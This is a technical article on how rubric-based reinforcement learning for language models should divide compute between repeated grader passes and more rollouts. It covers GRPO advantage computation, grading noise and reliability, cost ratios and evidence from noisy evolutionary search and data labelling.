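# Dividing compute between repeated grading and more rollouts in rubric-based reinforcement learning

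## How rollouts and grades become a training update

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks whose answers no program can check, such as medical advice or legal analysis. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final number with the known solution. Rubric-based training replaces that program with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, and a second language model that checks each item.

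In the literature, the policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete answer it generates for a prompt. A criterion is one requirement in the rubric. The grader, which some papers call a judge or verifier, is a second model that checks rollouts against the criteria. A verdict is the grader's pass or fail on one criterion, and a grading pass is one round of verdicts on all the criteria for one rollout.

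The same grader can pass an answer and then fail it on a second reading. A team with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between grading each rollout several times and generating more rollouts with one noisy grade each. The better choice depends on how verdicts change the policy, as following a single prompt shows.

### One prompt, from sampling to update

The policy first generates several rollouts for the same prompt, choosing words with some randomness so that the rollouts differ. The number of rollouts is the group size, G. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 rollouts per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and used OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini as the grader. Larger models had already written the rubrics from reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, and each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for "Essential",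 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a mistake that the answer should avoid.

The reward of a rollout is the weighted average of its verdicts:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here m is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Some rubrics give negative weights to things an answer should not do. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes these weights in the numerator but not the denominator. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and return one overall rating from 1 to 10. This performed better in their tests, but it gives no separate verdicts, so the analysis of noise in verdicts starts from the weighted average.

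A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. On a hard prompt it may be the best the policy can do, and on an easy one it may be poor. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing each rollout with the others from the same prompt. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a further model of about the same size as the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The result is the advantage of rollout i:

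Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) writes the standard deviation as the square root of (1/G) Σ (rⱼ − mean)². Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage.

The advantage then sets the direction and strength of the update. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive advantage changes the parameters to make the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The update for the prompt is (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x), where ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout yᵢ more probable for prompt x. Implementations usually limit how far one update can move the policy, and sometimes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but neither changes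 the advantages. The updated policy then generates rollouts for the next prompts.

Advantages are measured from the group mean, so they always add up to zero within a group. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, however good or bad the answers were. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, has a setting that turns it off.

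### Four rollouts and three criteria

Suppose the prompt asks for first aid for a minor burn. The rubric gives credit for recommending cooling the burn under running water (essential, 1.0), explaining when to see a doctor (important, 0.7) and mentioning a painkiller (optional, 0.3). Each weight is divided by the total of 2.0, so a pass on cooling adds 0.50 to the reward, a pass on the doctor criterion 0.35 and a pass on the painkiller 0.15. The policy generates four rollouts, A to D, and the grader grades each one once. The grader then grades rollout C again and changes its verdict on cooling from fail to pass, perhaps because C's only advice on cooling is to "run the tap over it for a bit".

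| Rollout | Cooling | Doctor | Painkiller | Reward, first pass | Advantage, first pass | Reward, C regraded | Advantage, C regraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | +1.56 | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.65 | −0.53 |
| C | fail, then pass | pass | fail | 0.35 | −1.14 | 0.85 | +0.53 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | 0.50 | −0.52 | 0.50 | −1.31 |

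Regrading C raises the group mean from 0.625 to 0.750 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.241 to 0.190. C's advantage changes from negative to positive, so the update now encourages an answer it would have discouraged. The regrade also affects the other answers' advantages. B's text, verdicts and reward are unchanged, yet it goes from slightly favoured to clearly disfavoured. D's negative advantage becomes two and a half times as large.

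Both parts of the formula contribute. C's extra 0.50 raises the group mean by a quarter of that, 0.125, which lowers every other rollout relative to the mean. The rewards are also closer together, so the standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the remaining gaps. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the first effect as an equation. If ξᵢ is the grading error in the reward of rollout i, the rollout's observed distance from the group mean is its true distance plus ξᵢ minus the group's average error, so a rollout graded without error is still shifted by that average. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) points out that normalisation with the full formula hides the size of an aberrant reward and spreads its effect over the whole group.

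*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) proposes measuring such damage directly. It recomputes the advantages of stored rollouts under different automatic checkers, then counts the rollouts whose advantage changes sign and the groups with at least one such change. In the burn group, changing one verdict out of twelve changed the sign of the advantage for half of the rollouts.

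Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which multiplies every advantage by √((G−1)/G), as *TAP* (2026) notes. For four rollouts the factor is 0.87. The signs and ranking of the advantages stay the same.

### Contrast and regrading noise

Changed verdicts like the one on rollout C are not rare. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the replies went against the model's own majority choice. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so this is something of a stress test. Turning off the randomness in the models' sampling reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Stronger graders are inconsistent too. For *RAR²*, researchers graded 100 fixed answers to finance and law questions four times with each of three newer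 models. GPT-6 Astra gave an answer the same total score all four times in 76% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in 40%.

To say how much this matters for training, one has to separate the variation that comes from the grader from the variation that comes from the answers. Take one criterion, and let q be the probability that the grader passes a given rollout on it. A rollout that plainly recommends running water might have q = 0.95, a vague one 0.5, and one that never mentions water 0.05. Now pick a rollout at random and grade it once. The variance of that verdict v is

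Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1−q)]

where E stands for the average over rollouts. Var(q) is the contrast between rollouts: how much they differ in the verdict the grader would give on average. The other term is regrading noise. For a rollout with pass probability q, a single verdict is a biased coin toss with variance q(1−q), which is largest at q = 0.5 and vanishes when the grader always returns the same verdict.

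The policy can learn something repeatable only from the contrast, which a single grading pass cannot measure. Suppose that on one criterion, half of the rollouts have q = 1 and half have q = 0, so the contrast, Var(q), is 0.25 and the noise is zero. On a second criterion, every rollout has q = 0.5, so the contrast is zero and the noise is 0.25. Graded once, both criteria produce equal numbers of passes and fails on average, with the same total variance of 0.25. GRPO would compute advantages of the same size for both, but those on the second criterion would be due entirely to chance. A second pass distinguishes the two criteria, because all the verdicts on the first repeat and about half of those on the second change.

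*RAR²* shows that with one verdict per rollout, the probability of the observed data depends only on the average pass rate, whatever the group size. Sampling a thousand rollouts would therefore estimate the pass rate very precisely but leave the split between contrast and noise unknown. Estimating that split requires a second verdict on at least some rollouts.

Contrast here means differences as judged by one grader. If the grader reliably passes answers that recommend putting butter on a burn, those answers have a q near 1, and the mistake counts as contrast. This error is persistent, so regrading the answers with the same grader only repeats it.

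### Reliability

The share of the variance that comes from contrast is the single-pass reliability:

φ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + E[q(1−q)])

φ runs from 0, where verdicts carry no repeatable information about which rollout is better, to 1, where regrading never changes a verdict. It is also the correlation between two verdicts on the same rollout, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. A grader with a φ of 0.2 can still distinguish better rollouts from weaker ones to some extent. Suppose the better half of the rollouts pass a criterion 72% of the time and the weaker half 28%. Then φ is about 0.2, and two gradings of the same rollout disagree in about 40% of cases, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

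Suppose the grader makes K passes over each rollout and the reward uses the average verdict. K is the repeat count. Averaging leaves the contrast alone and, if the passes are independent of one another, divides the noise by K. The variance of the averaged verdict is therefore Var(q) + E[q(1−q)]/K, and the share that comes from contrast becomes

reliability with K passes = Kφ / (1 + (K−1)φ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how much lengthening a test improves its reliability. For φ = 0.2, it gives a reliability of 0.20 with one pass, 0.43 with three and 0.56 with five. The first two extra passes add 0.23 and the next two add 0.13. Reaching 0.80 takes 16 passes.

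*RAR²* applies the formula to each criterion separately, but the policy learns from the whole reward, which can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose each of the three burn criteria has φ = 0.2, a pass rate of one half, and noise independent of the others. If the pass probabilities on the three criteria are unrelated across rollouts, the reward also has a reliability of 0.2. If they rise and fall together, the differences between rollouts add up while the noise partly cancels, and the reward's reliability is 0.39. The Spearman–Brown formula also works for the total score, provided that φ is the reliability of the total score.

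Published reliability figures may not apply directly to a GRPO group. Yagubyan computes an intraclass correlation across answers to different questions, so differences between the questions count as differences between the answers. The rollouts in a GRPO group all come from one policy and one prompt, so they probably resemble each other more, which would make the same grader less reliable within the group than the published figure suggests. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses the same statistic to measure how far different judges agree on an answer, so a high value does not directly show how much one grader's scores vary when it grades the same answer twice.

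### Three ways to spend the same money

The number of grading passes in an update is the number of prompts times G times K. Yin and colleagues trained with 16 rollouts per prompt and graded each rollout five times, or 80 passes per prompt. The same 80 passes could grade 80 rollouts of that prompt once each, or 16 rollouts for each of five prompts, also once each. Both alternatives use more compute overall because they require generating 64 more rollouts.

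More grading passes, more rollouts and more prompts also improve different things. With a single-pass reliability of 0.2, going from one pass to five raises the reliability of each averaged verdict to 0.56 but adds no new answers to compare. Going from 16 rollouts to 80 leaves each reward as noisy as before, but the update averages over more answers and the group mean becomes more accurate. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this mean is itself an estimate, typically from only 4 to 16 samples. Adding prompts makes neither the rewards nor the group means more accurate, but it spreads the update over a wider range of tasks.

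## How grader calls multiply and what they cost

A training update usually covers several prompts. Yin and colleagues used 16 prompts per update with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 256 rollouts. Five grading passes over each rollout make 1,280 passes. The number of calls per pass depends on how many criteria each call covers. In joint grading, one call covers the whole rubric and returns every verdict. In separate grading, each criterion gets its own call, so a rubric with ten criteria takes ten calls per pass.

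| Calls per update, 256 rollouts | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint grading | 256 | 1,280 |
| Separate grading, 10 criteria | 2,560 | 12,800 |

With a ten-criterion rubric, a team that grades each criterion in a separate call could switch to grading them all in one call, raise its repeat count from one to five and still halve its calls. The pseudocode in *RAR²* requests five complete sets of verdicts per rollout, so its graders apparently judged all the criteria together.

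Rubrics can be much longer than ten criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also trained on 256 rollouts per update (32 prompts with 8 rollouts each) and made a separate call for every criterion. On medical questions, one grading pass took 7,716 calls per update, or about 30 per rollout. Five passes would have taken nearly 39,000 calls.

### What sets the price of a pass

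Each of those 7,716 calls contained instructions, the question, the policy's answer and one criterion, and the grader replied with a one-word verdict. The average call had about 1,440 input tokens and 6 output tokens. One pass over one rollout took thirty calls, or about 43,000 input tokens, most of which were the same question and answer repeated in every call.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The service running the grader stores its intermediate computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later call starts with the same text. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading framework that makes one call per criterion and uses prompt caching to offset the expense. In the template that Yazdani and colleagues used, the criterion comes last, so all the calls about one rollout could reuse the computation for everything before it.

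Input caching works even better for repeated passes, because the second pass has exactly the same input as the first. With a good cache, only the output of passes two to five is billed at full price. A cache of finished replies, however, would answer the second request with the stored first verdict, so the extra pass would add no information.

Output becomes the larger expense when the grader reasons before it answers. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Gemini-3-Flash at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. At those prices, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 6,000 tokens of input, and caching does not help because the grader writes new reasoning each time. Yazdani and colleagues turned reasoning off. Yin and colleagues ran their grader, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at high reasoning effort. They had reason to, since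 the grader agreed with human experts more often as its reasoning effort rose.

The choice of grader matters as much. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash grade reports from three research systems on 65 questions. Gemini was five to six times cheaper and ranked the systems in the same order, but the two graders disagreed on about one verdict in five. Averaging over 65 questions can keep the ranking stable despite that much disagreement, but a training update depends on comparing a few answers to one question.

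*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller graders. It compared an 8-billion-parameter grader that writes out its verdicts with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The probe is a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal state after it has read the answer and one criterion, and outputs a probability that the answer meets the criterion, without generating any text. Over matched training runs on science questions, grading took 8,390 seconds with the probe and 89,912 seconds with the 8B grader, 10.7 times as long. The policy trained with the probe also got a higher rubric score from GPT-4o, 0.643 against 0.594.

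That ratio reflects both a smaller model and a way of reading the verdict that takes less compute, so it does not isolate the effect of size. Larger probes did not improve the policy, which scored 0.588 with a 4B probe and 0.506 with an 8B one, although both probes matched GPT-4o's verdicts slightly better than the 1.7B probe on a fixed set of answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many rollouts rewards near the extremes, which left less variation within each group. A probe involves no sampling, so a second pass would return almost the same probability as the first, and teams that use a probe are in effect choosing a single grading pass.

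Combining the verdicts into a reward takes almost no compute by comparison. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly elaborate rule that reduces the credit for a criterion when another criterion it depends on fails, but the computation grows only in proportion to the number of criteria and the links between them.

Xie and colleagues paid $14.53 for GPT-4o to label 3,000 answers against rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria, or about half a cent per answer. At that price, 1,280 passes per update would cost $6.20, or $6,200 over 1,000 updates. One pass per rollout would cost $1,240 over the same 1,000 updates.

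### The cost ratio

Whether $6,200 is a lot depends on what the rollouts cost. An extra grading pass costs only itself. An extra rollout costs the computation to generate it, its share of the training computation, and at least one grading pass. The useful quantity is therefore the cost ratio:

λ = (cost of generating and training on one rollout) / (cost of one grading pass)

If one grading pass is the unit of cost, a rollout with K passes costs λ + K, and a group of G rollouts costs G(λ + K). The same increase in K can be expensive or fairly cheap:

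| Cost ratio λ | Cost per rollout, K = 1 | Cost per rollout, K = 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 11 | 15 | 1.4 times |

With λ = 0.5, grading each rollout once instead of five times would allow almost four times as many rollouts on the same budget. With λ = 10, it would allow only 36% more. The ratio λ also enters the formula for the best repeat count under a fixed budget.

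The timings Yazdani and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of λ. In their medical runs, generating the rollouts, computing their probabilities and updating the policy took about 603 seconds per update on eight A100 GPUs. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, that is about 1.0 cent per rollout. Their grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but at the Gemini-3-Flash prices above, a grading pass of 30 separate calls would cost about 2.2 cents without caching, which would make λ roughly 0.5.

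If the same grader received all 30 criteria in one call, and each criterion added 40 tokens, the pass would take about 2,600 input tokens instead of 43,000 and cost about 0.18 cents. This would raise λ to nearly 6, even with the same policy, rollouts and rubric. A cost ratio from one training setup is therefore a poor estimate for another unless both organise their grading in the same way.

The ratio also depends on how much of the policy's output the grader reads. In the same runs, the policy reasoned at length before answering, and the researchers removed that reasoning before grading. This makes λ higher because the policy spends compute on tokens the grader never reads. In RubricEM, the policy is a research agent that searches the web, and the grader reads the whole record of its searches and notes as well as the final report. Long rollouts therefore increase the compute needed for both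 generation and grading.

### Savings that leave the repeat count at one

The estimate above suggests that joint grading saves far more than most teams could by cutting repeated grading passes. Li and colleagues report actual call counts for a system that grades jointly. Each update covered 32 questions with 8 rollouts each, and the grader scored each rollout on all its criteria in one call, for 256 scoring calls. Another 32 calls, one per question, compared the rollouts to write new criteria. With roughly 8 to 15 criteria per rollout, grading each criterion separately would have needed between 2,048 and 3,840 scoring calls.

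RubricEM estimates that its grading cost 60–70% less than that of DR Tulu, an earlier research agent whose training scored each criterion separately. The estimate is based on token counts and list prices, and the two systems differ in more than the number of calls. DR Tulu used GPT-4.1-mini for scoring, at $0.40 per million input tokens, and GPT-4.1 for writing criteria, at $2.00. RubricEM used Gemini-3-Flash for both, at $0.50. It also graded four stages of the agent's work, while DR Tulu graded only the final answer. RubricEM paid slightly more per input token for scoring, so that price cannot explain the saving, but cheaper criterion writing may account for part of it.

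Joint grading takes fewer calls, but that saving isn't worthwhile if the verdicts become too much worse. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate calls because a grader that considers several criteria together may confuse them, or let a good impression on one raise its verdict on another. Joint verdicts also come from a single reply, so one misreading of the answer could change several at once. Noise in the verdicts would then cancel less when the reward adds them up.

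The best broad comparison supports keeping the rubric whole. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested five grading methods with five language models on four expert-graded benchmarks. Using a single rubric reduced scoring error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. An itemised list sometimes helped with small models or tasks with many criteria.

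These results concern how close a total score comes to an expert's, and they involve no training. A grader could match experts well on average and still be poor at telling apart 16 similar answers from one policy. Gunjal and colleagues found that one overall rating worked better in training than a weighted sum of verdicts, which is consistent with these results. But neither study directly compares ten verdicts from one call with ten verdicts from ten calls as a training reward. There is little evidence so far that the extra calls improve accuracy enough to justify the compute they use.

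A different way to save is to grade only some of the criteria. Many criteria tell the policy nothing on a given update: Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every rollout in a group. Their method borrows from adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each exam question according to the answers so far. It models the chance that a rollout of quality z passes a criterion as

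P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates better rollouts from worse ones. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The information that a verdict gives about z is then

I = a² f(u)² / (P(1 − P)), with u = a(z − b)

where f is the normal density. Information is highest when the rollout has an even chance of passing. With a = 1 it is 0.64 at that point, and only 0.12 for a criterion that the rollout passes 98% of the time. The method estimates the quality of each rollout, adds up the information from each ungraded criterion across the group, and has the grader judge the criterion with the highest total. It then updates the quality estimates and repeats until the budget runs out.

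With half of the criteria graded, the share of criteria that the trained policy satisfied, averaged over four datasets, was within 0.1 percentage points of the share for ordinary GRPO with full grading. On medical questions, the number of grader calls fell by 49%, and the median update time fell from 2,336 to 1,787 seconds. Grading a random half of the criteria lowered ordinary GRPO's result by 2.3 points.

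The 0.1-point result makes reduced grading look a little better than it is, because the method also changes the reward, replacing the weighted average with its own estimate of quality. With every criterion graded, that reward scored 1.2 points above ordinary GRPO, so halving the grading removed nearly all of the gain. Each condition had only one training run. In a separate test, the method could skip only 21% of criteria on average before the correlation between its advantages and those from full grading fell below 95%, compared with 10% for random selection.

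Grading fewer criteria saves a smaller share of the price in a joint call than in separate calls, because the grader has to read the answer however many criteria follow it. In the 30-criterion example above, dropping 15 criteria would cut the price of a joint pass by about 30%. The adaptive method also cannot run in one joint call, because it uses each verdict to choose the next criterion. Choosing all the criteria in advance would avoid this problem, and in the same correlation test it was nearly as good, skipping 19%.

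### Why elapsed time misleads

Training papers often report compute use as elapsed time, which can hide most of the grading. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the 8B grader used 10.7 times as much grading time as the probe, but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long (11.2 hours against 8.9). Many grading calls ran at the same time, so 25 hours of grading fit within the 11.2-hour run. Generating rollouts and updating the policy took the same effort in both runs.

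Elapsed time can also make grading look more expensive than it is. In Yazdani and colleagues' medical runs, grading took 1,451 seconds of a typical 2,274-second update, but their software sent only eight calls at a time. At about 1.5 seconds per call, sending eighty at a time would have cut grading to under two and a half minutes, provided the service allowed it. The bill would have been the same, but a cost ratio computed from elapsed seconds would have risen from 0.4 to 4.

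Waiting costs money when it leaves rented GPUs idle. Li and colleagues started their main run on 32 GPUs and reduced the number to 16 after a week because external services could not keep up.

The training times reported in *RAR²* do not measure how much compute repeated grading uses. Over 1,000 updates, training took 2.9% longer on finance and law questions and 1.6% longer on health questions than with the standard weighted-average reward. Yin and colleagues credit the small increase to running the grader calls in parallel. However, the baseline in their main results also averages K verdicts per criterion, and they do not give the baseline's K for the timing comparison. If the baseline also made five passes, the extra time covers only estimating each criterion's reliability and removing the unreliable ones. If it made one pass, the small increase shows that the grading server had enough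 capacity to absorb four more without delaying training much.

The hardware gives a better idea of how much compute grading uses. The 4B policy trained on eight H20 GPUs, while the grader ran on a separate server with 16, so two thirds of the GPUs were used for grading. If both sets stayed reserved for the whole run and handled 256 rollouts and 1,280 grading passes per update, each rollout used 1/32 of a GPU's time per update and each pass used 1/80. A rollout therefore took 2.5 times as much GPU time as a grading pass. At that ratio, going from one pass to five more than doubles the total GPU time per rollout, including grading. Yin and colleagues also trained a 30B policy on 32 GPUs with the same grading server, which raises the ratio to 10 and lowers the increase to 36%.

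## The case for grading once and sampling more rollouts

The argument for spending spare compute on new rollouts instead of second grades has four steps:

1. Regrading noise averages to zero. Over many verdicts, lucky passes and unlucky fails cancel.
2. A training update averages over many rollouts, so much of the noise cancels even when the grader reads each rollout only once.
3. A new rollout brings a fresh draw of noise, which helps the averaging as much as a second grade would. It also brings a new sample of what the policy writes.
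4. A second grade of an old rollout therefore buys less than a first grade of a new one.

Averaging over different texts can produce a useful update even though no single rollout ends up with an accurate reward. Suppose the policy writes 80 answers to the burn question and 40 of them clearly recommend running water. The grader passes those 40 on the cooling criterion 72% of the time and the others 28% of the time. About 29 of the 40 good answers pass, against about 11 of the rest. Many individual verdicts are wrong, but the update as a whole still favours running water. A feature unrelated to cooling, such as a friendly greeting, appears about equally often among the passes and the fails, so the update does not consistently reinforce or discourage it.

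### Counting the variance

Each rollout contributes its advantage times the direction that makes it more probable. Let V be the variance of that contribution across rollouts with a noise-free grader, and let N be the variance that one grading pass adds. If the update averages over n rollouts with K independent passes each, the variance of the average is

(V + N/K) / n

The total number of passes is M = nK, so the same variance is also

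(KV + N) / M

The noise term, N/M, depends only on the total number of passes, so a second grade of an old rollout reduces it as much as a first grade of a new one. For a fixed number of passes, the other term grows with K because grading each rollout more times leaves fewer distinct rollouts. K = 1 therefore always gives the smallest variance.

With V = 0.2 and N = 0.8, single-pass reliability is 0.2. On a budget of 80 grading passes, 80 rollouts graded once give a variance of 0.0125, while 16 rollouts graded five times give 0.0225, or 1.8 times as much. Grading about 44 rollouts once would match that higher variance with 44 passes instead of 80. With a much noisier grader, at a reliability of 0.05, the ratio falls to 1.2 because most of the variance is then grading noise, which both plans reduce by the same amount.

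This calculation ignores the compute that rollouts use in training. As the compute ratio λ rises, the extra rollouts offset more of the benefit. The formula also assumes a fixed baseline and no division by the group's standard deviation, whereas GRPO computes both the baseline and the standard deviation from the noisy rewards. The argument is therefore strongest where producing candidates takes few resources and evaluating them takes many, which is the setting where researchers first made it.

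### Noisy evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the next population from the better ones. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, studied how to divide effort between scoring each candidate accurately and scoring more candidates in each round. They showed analytically that less accurate scoring makes the search more efficient in some cases, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images.

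*Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem* (Yu, Goldberg and Sastry, 2003) calculates when partial scoring saves computation. The algorithm had to find a string of 100 ones, and it scored each candidate on a random sample of its bits. With the population fixed at 500, small samples were best. By their formula, scoring one bit instead of all 100 reduced the search's total computation by a factor of about five, provided that creating a candidate took no more computation than reading one bit. If creating a candidate took as much computation as reading 20 bits, the best sample was 20 bits, and the reduction was only a factor of about 1.3.

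But Yu and colleagues had deliberately made the population of 500 larger than the search needed. When they set the population size according to the noise, the saving disappeared. Under one standard sizing rule, scoring all 100 bits took the least work, and under another, the total work differed by only about 1% between scoring one bit and scoring all 100. Similarly, noisy grades do little harm in a training run if each update already contains more rollouts than it needs. If it doesn't, the team has to add rollouts to offset the noise, and the comparison should include the compute they use.

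The most direct recent test under a fixed budget also comes from outside language models. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studies CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that draws a generation of candidates from a probability distribution, ranks them by score and shifts the distribution towards the top of the ranking. Wang and Lu fixed the total number of evaluations, so repeating evaluations left fewer generations. On their 40-dimensional problems, with 15 candidates per generation and a budget of 8,000 evaluations, CMA-ES could run for 533 generations if it evaluated each candidate once and 53 if it evaluated each one ten times.

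The paper's own method estimates how noisy the ranking is and gives each candidate the average weight it would receive over many simulated rankings. This takes at most one extra evaluation per generation. If a short test shows that the ranking is stable, the method reverts to plain CMA-ES, which evaluates every candidate once and ignores the noise. Over 1,650 paired comparisons, the method beat evaluating each candidate ten times in 85.6% of cases and five times in 79.3%, but it beat plain CMA-ES in only 54.3%. Most of its advantage over repeated evaluation therefore seems to come from not repeating evaluations, with the weighting adding a little on problems where noise often changes the ranking.

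Wang and Lu explain why repeats did so poorly. The chance of putting two candidates in the wrong order falls exponentially with the number of repeats multiplied by the square of the gap between the candidates. Near the cut-off between selected and rejected candidates the gaps are tiny, so repeats help least where the ranking matters most. This explanation applies poorly to GRPO because GRPO has no cut-off, and a second grade makes every rollout's reward more accurate, however close it is to another rollout's. The study also used the saved evaluations to run more generations, not larger ones. In language-model training that corresponds to more updates, so the study is better evidence for grading once than for enlarging the group.

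### When repeated evaluation is essential

*Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) gives a case in which a search needs repeated evaluations. The algorithm keeps one string of n bits, randomly varies it, and keeps whichever string scores higher. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise flips one random bit before every evaluation. With one evaluation per score, the expected time to find the all-ones string grows exponentially with n. Averaging on the order of n⁴ log n evaluations per score makes the expected time polynomial, but with n⁵ or more it is exponential again.

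The first half of this result shows how much the case for single grades depends on having a batch. This algorithm makes each decision by comparing two scores once, so one unlucky score can make it discard the better string, with no other candidates whose errors might cancel that error out. A GRPO update with 256 rollouts is much less sensitive to any single score.

The return to exponential time has a different cause. Flipping a bit can only lower the perfect string's score, but it sometimes corrects a string whose only zero is the last bit. The flawed string's average score is therefore higher by 1/n. Averaging removes random error but not this bias, so with enough repeats the algorithm reliably selects the flawed string.

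Qian and colleagues also prove that keeping a population can solve a problem that repeated evaluation cannot. In their example, the noise replaces a score with its mirror image half of the time, so every string has the same average score and no number of repeats can separate good strings from bad. A population of about 3 log n strings still solves the problem quickly. Earlier results that they cite show the opposite under heavy Gaussian noise, where repeated evaluation succeeds in polynomial time and a growing parent population does not. Which method works depends on the noise and the selection rule, so no general theorem favours more candidates.

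### One label or several

Teams that pay workers to label training data face the same choice, and the evidence there is closer to a grader's pass or fail. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, asked whether a fixed number of labels should go to many examples once or to fewer examples several times. With r labels per example, their upper bound on the trained model's excess error is proportional to

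√r / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average probability that still rests on the wrong class after seeing the r labels. More labels per example lower β, but √r rises because fewer examples remain. For a single yes-or-no label from a worker who errs with probability ρ, β is 2ρ(1−ρ). Putting numbers into the formula shows where the balance changes:

| Worker accuracy | Bound factor, one label each | Bound factor, three labels each |
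|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |

Labelling each example once is better than labelling it repeatedly when labels are 90% accurate, but not when they are 70% accurate. Khetan and colleagues put the threshold at 82.5%. The result assumes a large label budget and unlabelled examples that cost almost nothing.

In their experiments, labelling once remained best at much lower accuracy. In one test on small images in ten categories, a single label per image gave the best model even though only a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, for an average accuracy of 28%. But the training method estimated how reliable each worker was by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. With a standard method that lacks this step, results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. A training run with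 one grader has no reliable and unreliable workers to tell apart, so the theorem is a better guide to rubric grading than these experiments.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) ran a simpler comparison in *Clean or Annotate*, on four language tasks with three models of different sizes. With 12,000 labels in total, labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote. Averaged over the models, labelling once scored 81.5 against 80.4 for detecting offensive language, and 58.7 against 56.9 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

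A mixed plan did slightly better still. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and used the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 examples with the largest training error. The scores rose to 81.6 and 59.1. Repeated labels were worth collecting only when the team aimed them at likely mistakes instead of spreading them over every example.

### How much noise training tolerates

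If an update averages out most grading noise, a language model should train nearly as well on noisy rewards as on exact ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by corrupting the rewards of Qwen3 8B as it learned to solve short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of the problem's three unit tests that it passed. Each time a problem came up, the researchers made a new random draw and, with probability ε, reversed every test result for all 16 programs. They measured progress with uncorrupted tests on 90 other problems, where the model scored 0.487 before training.

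| Flip rate ε | Training runs | Score late in training | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

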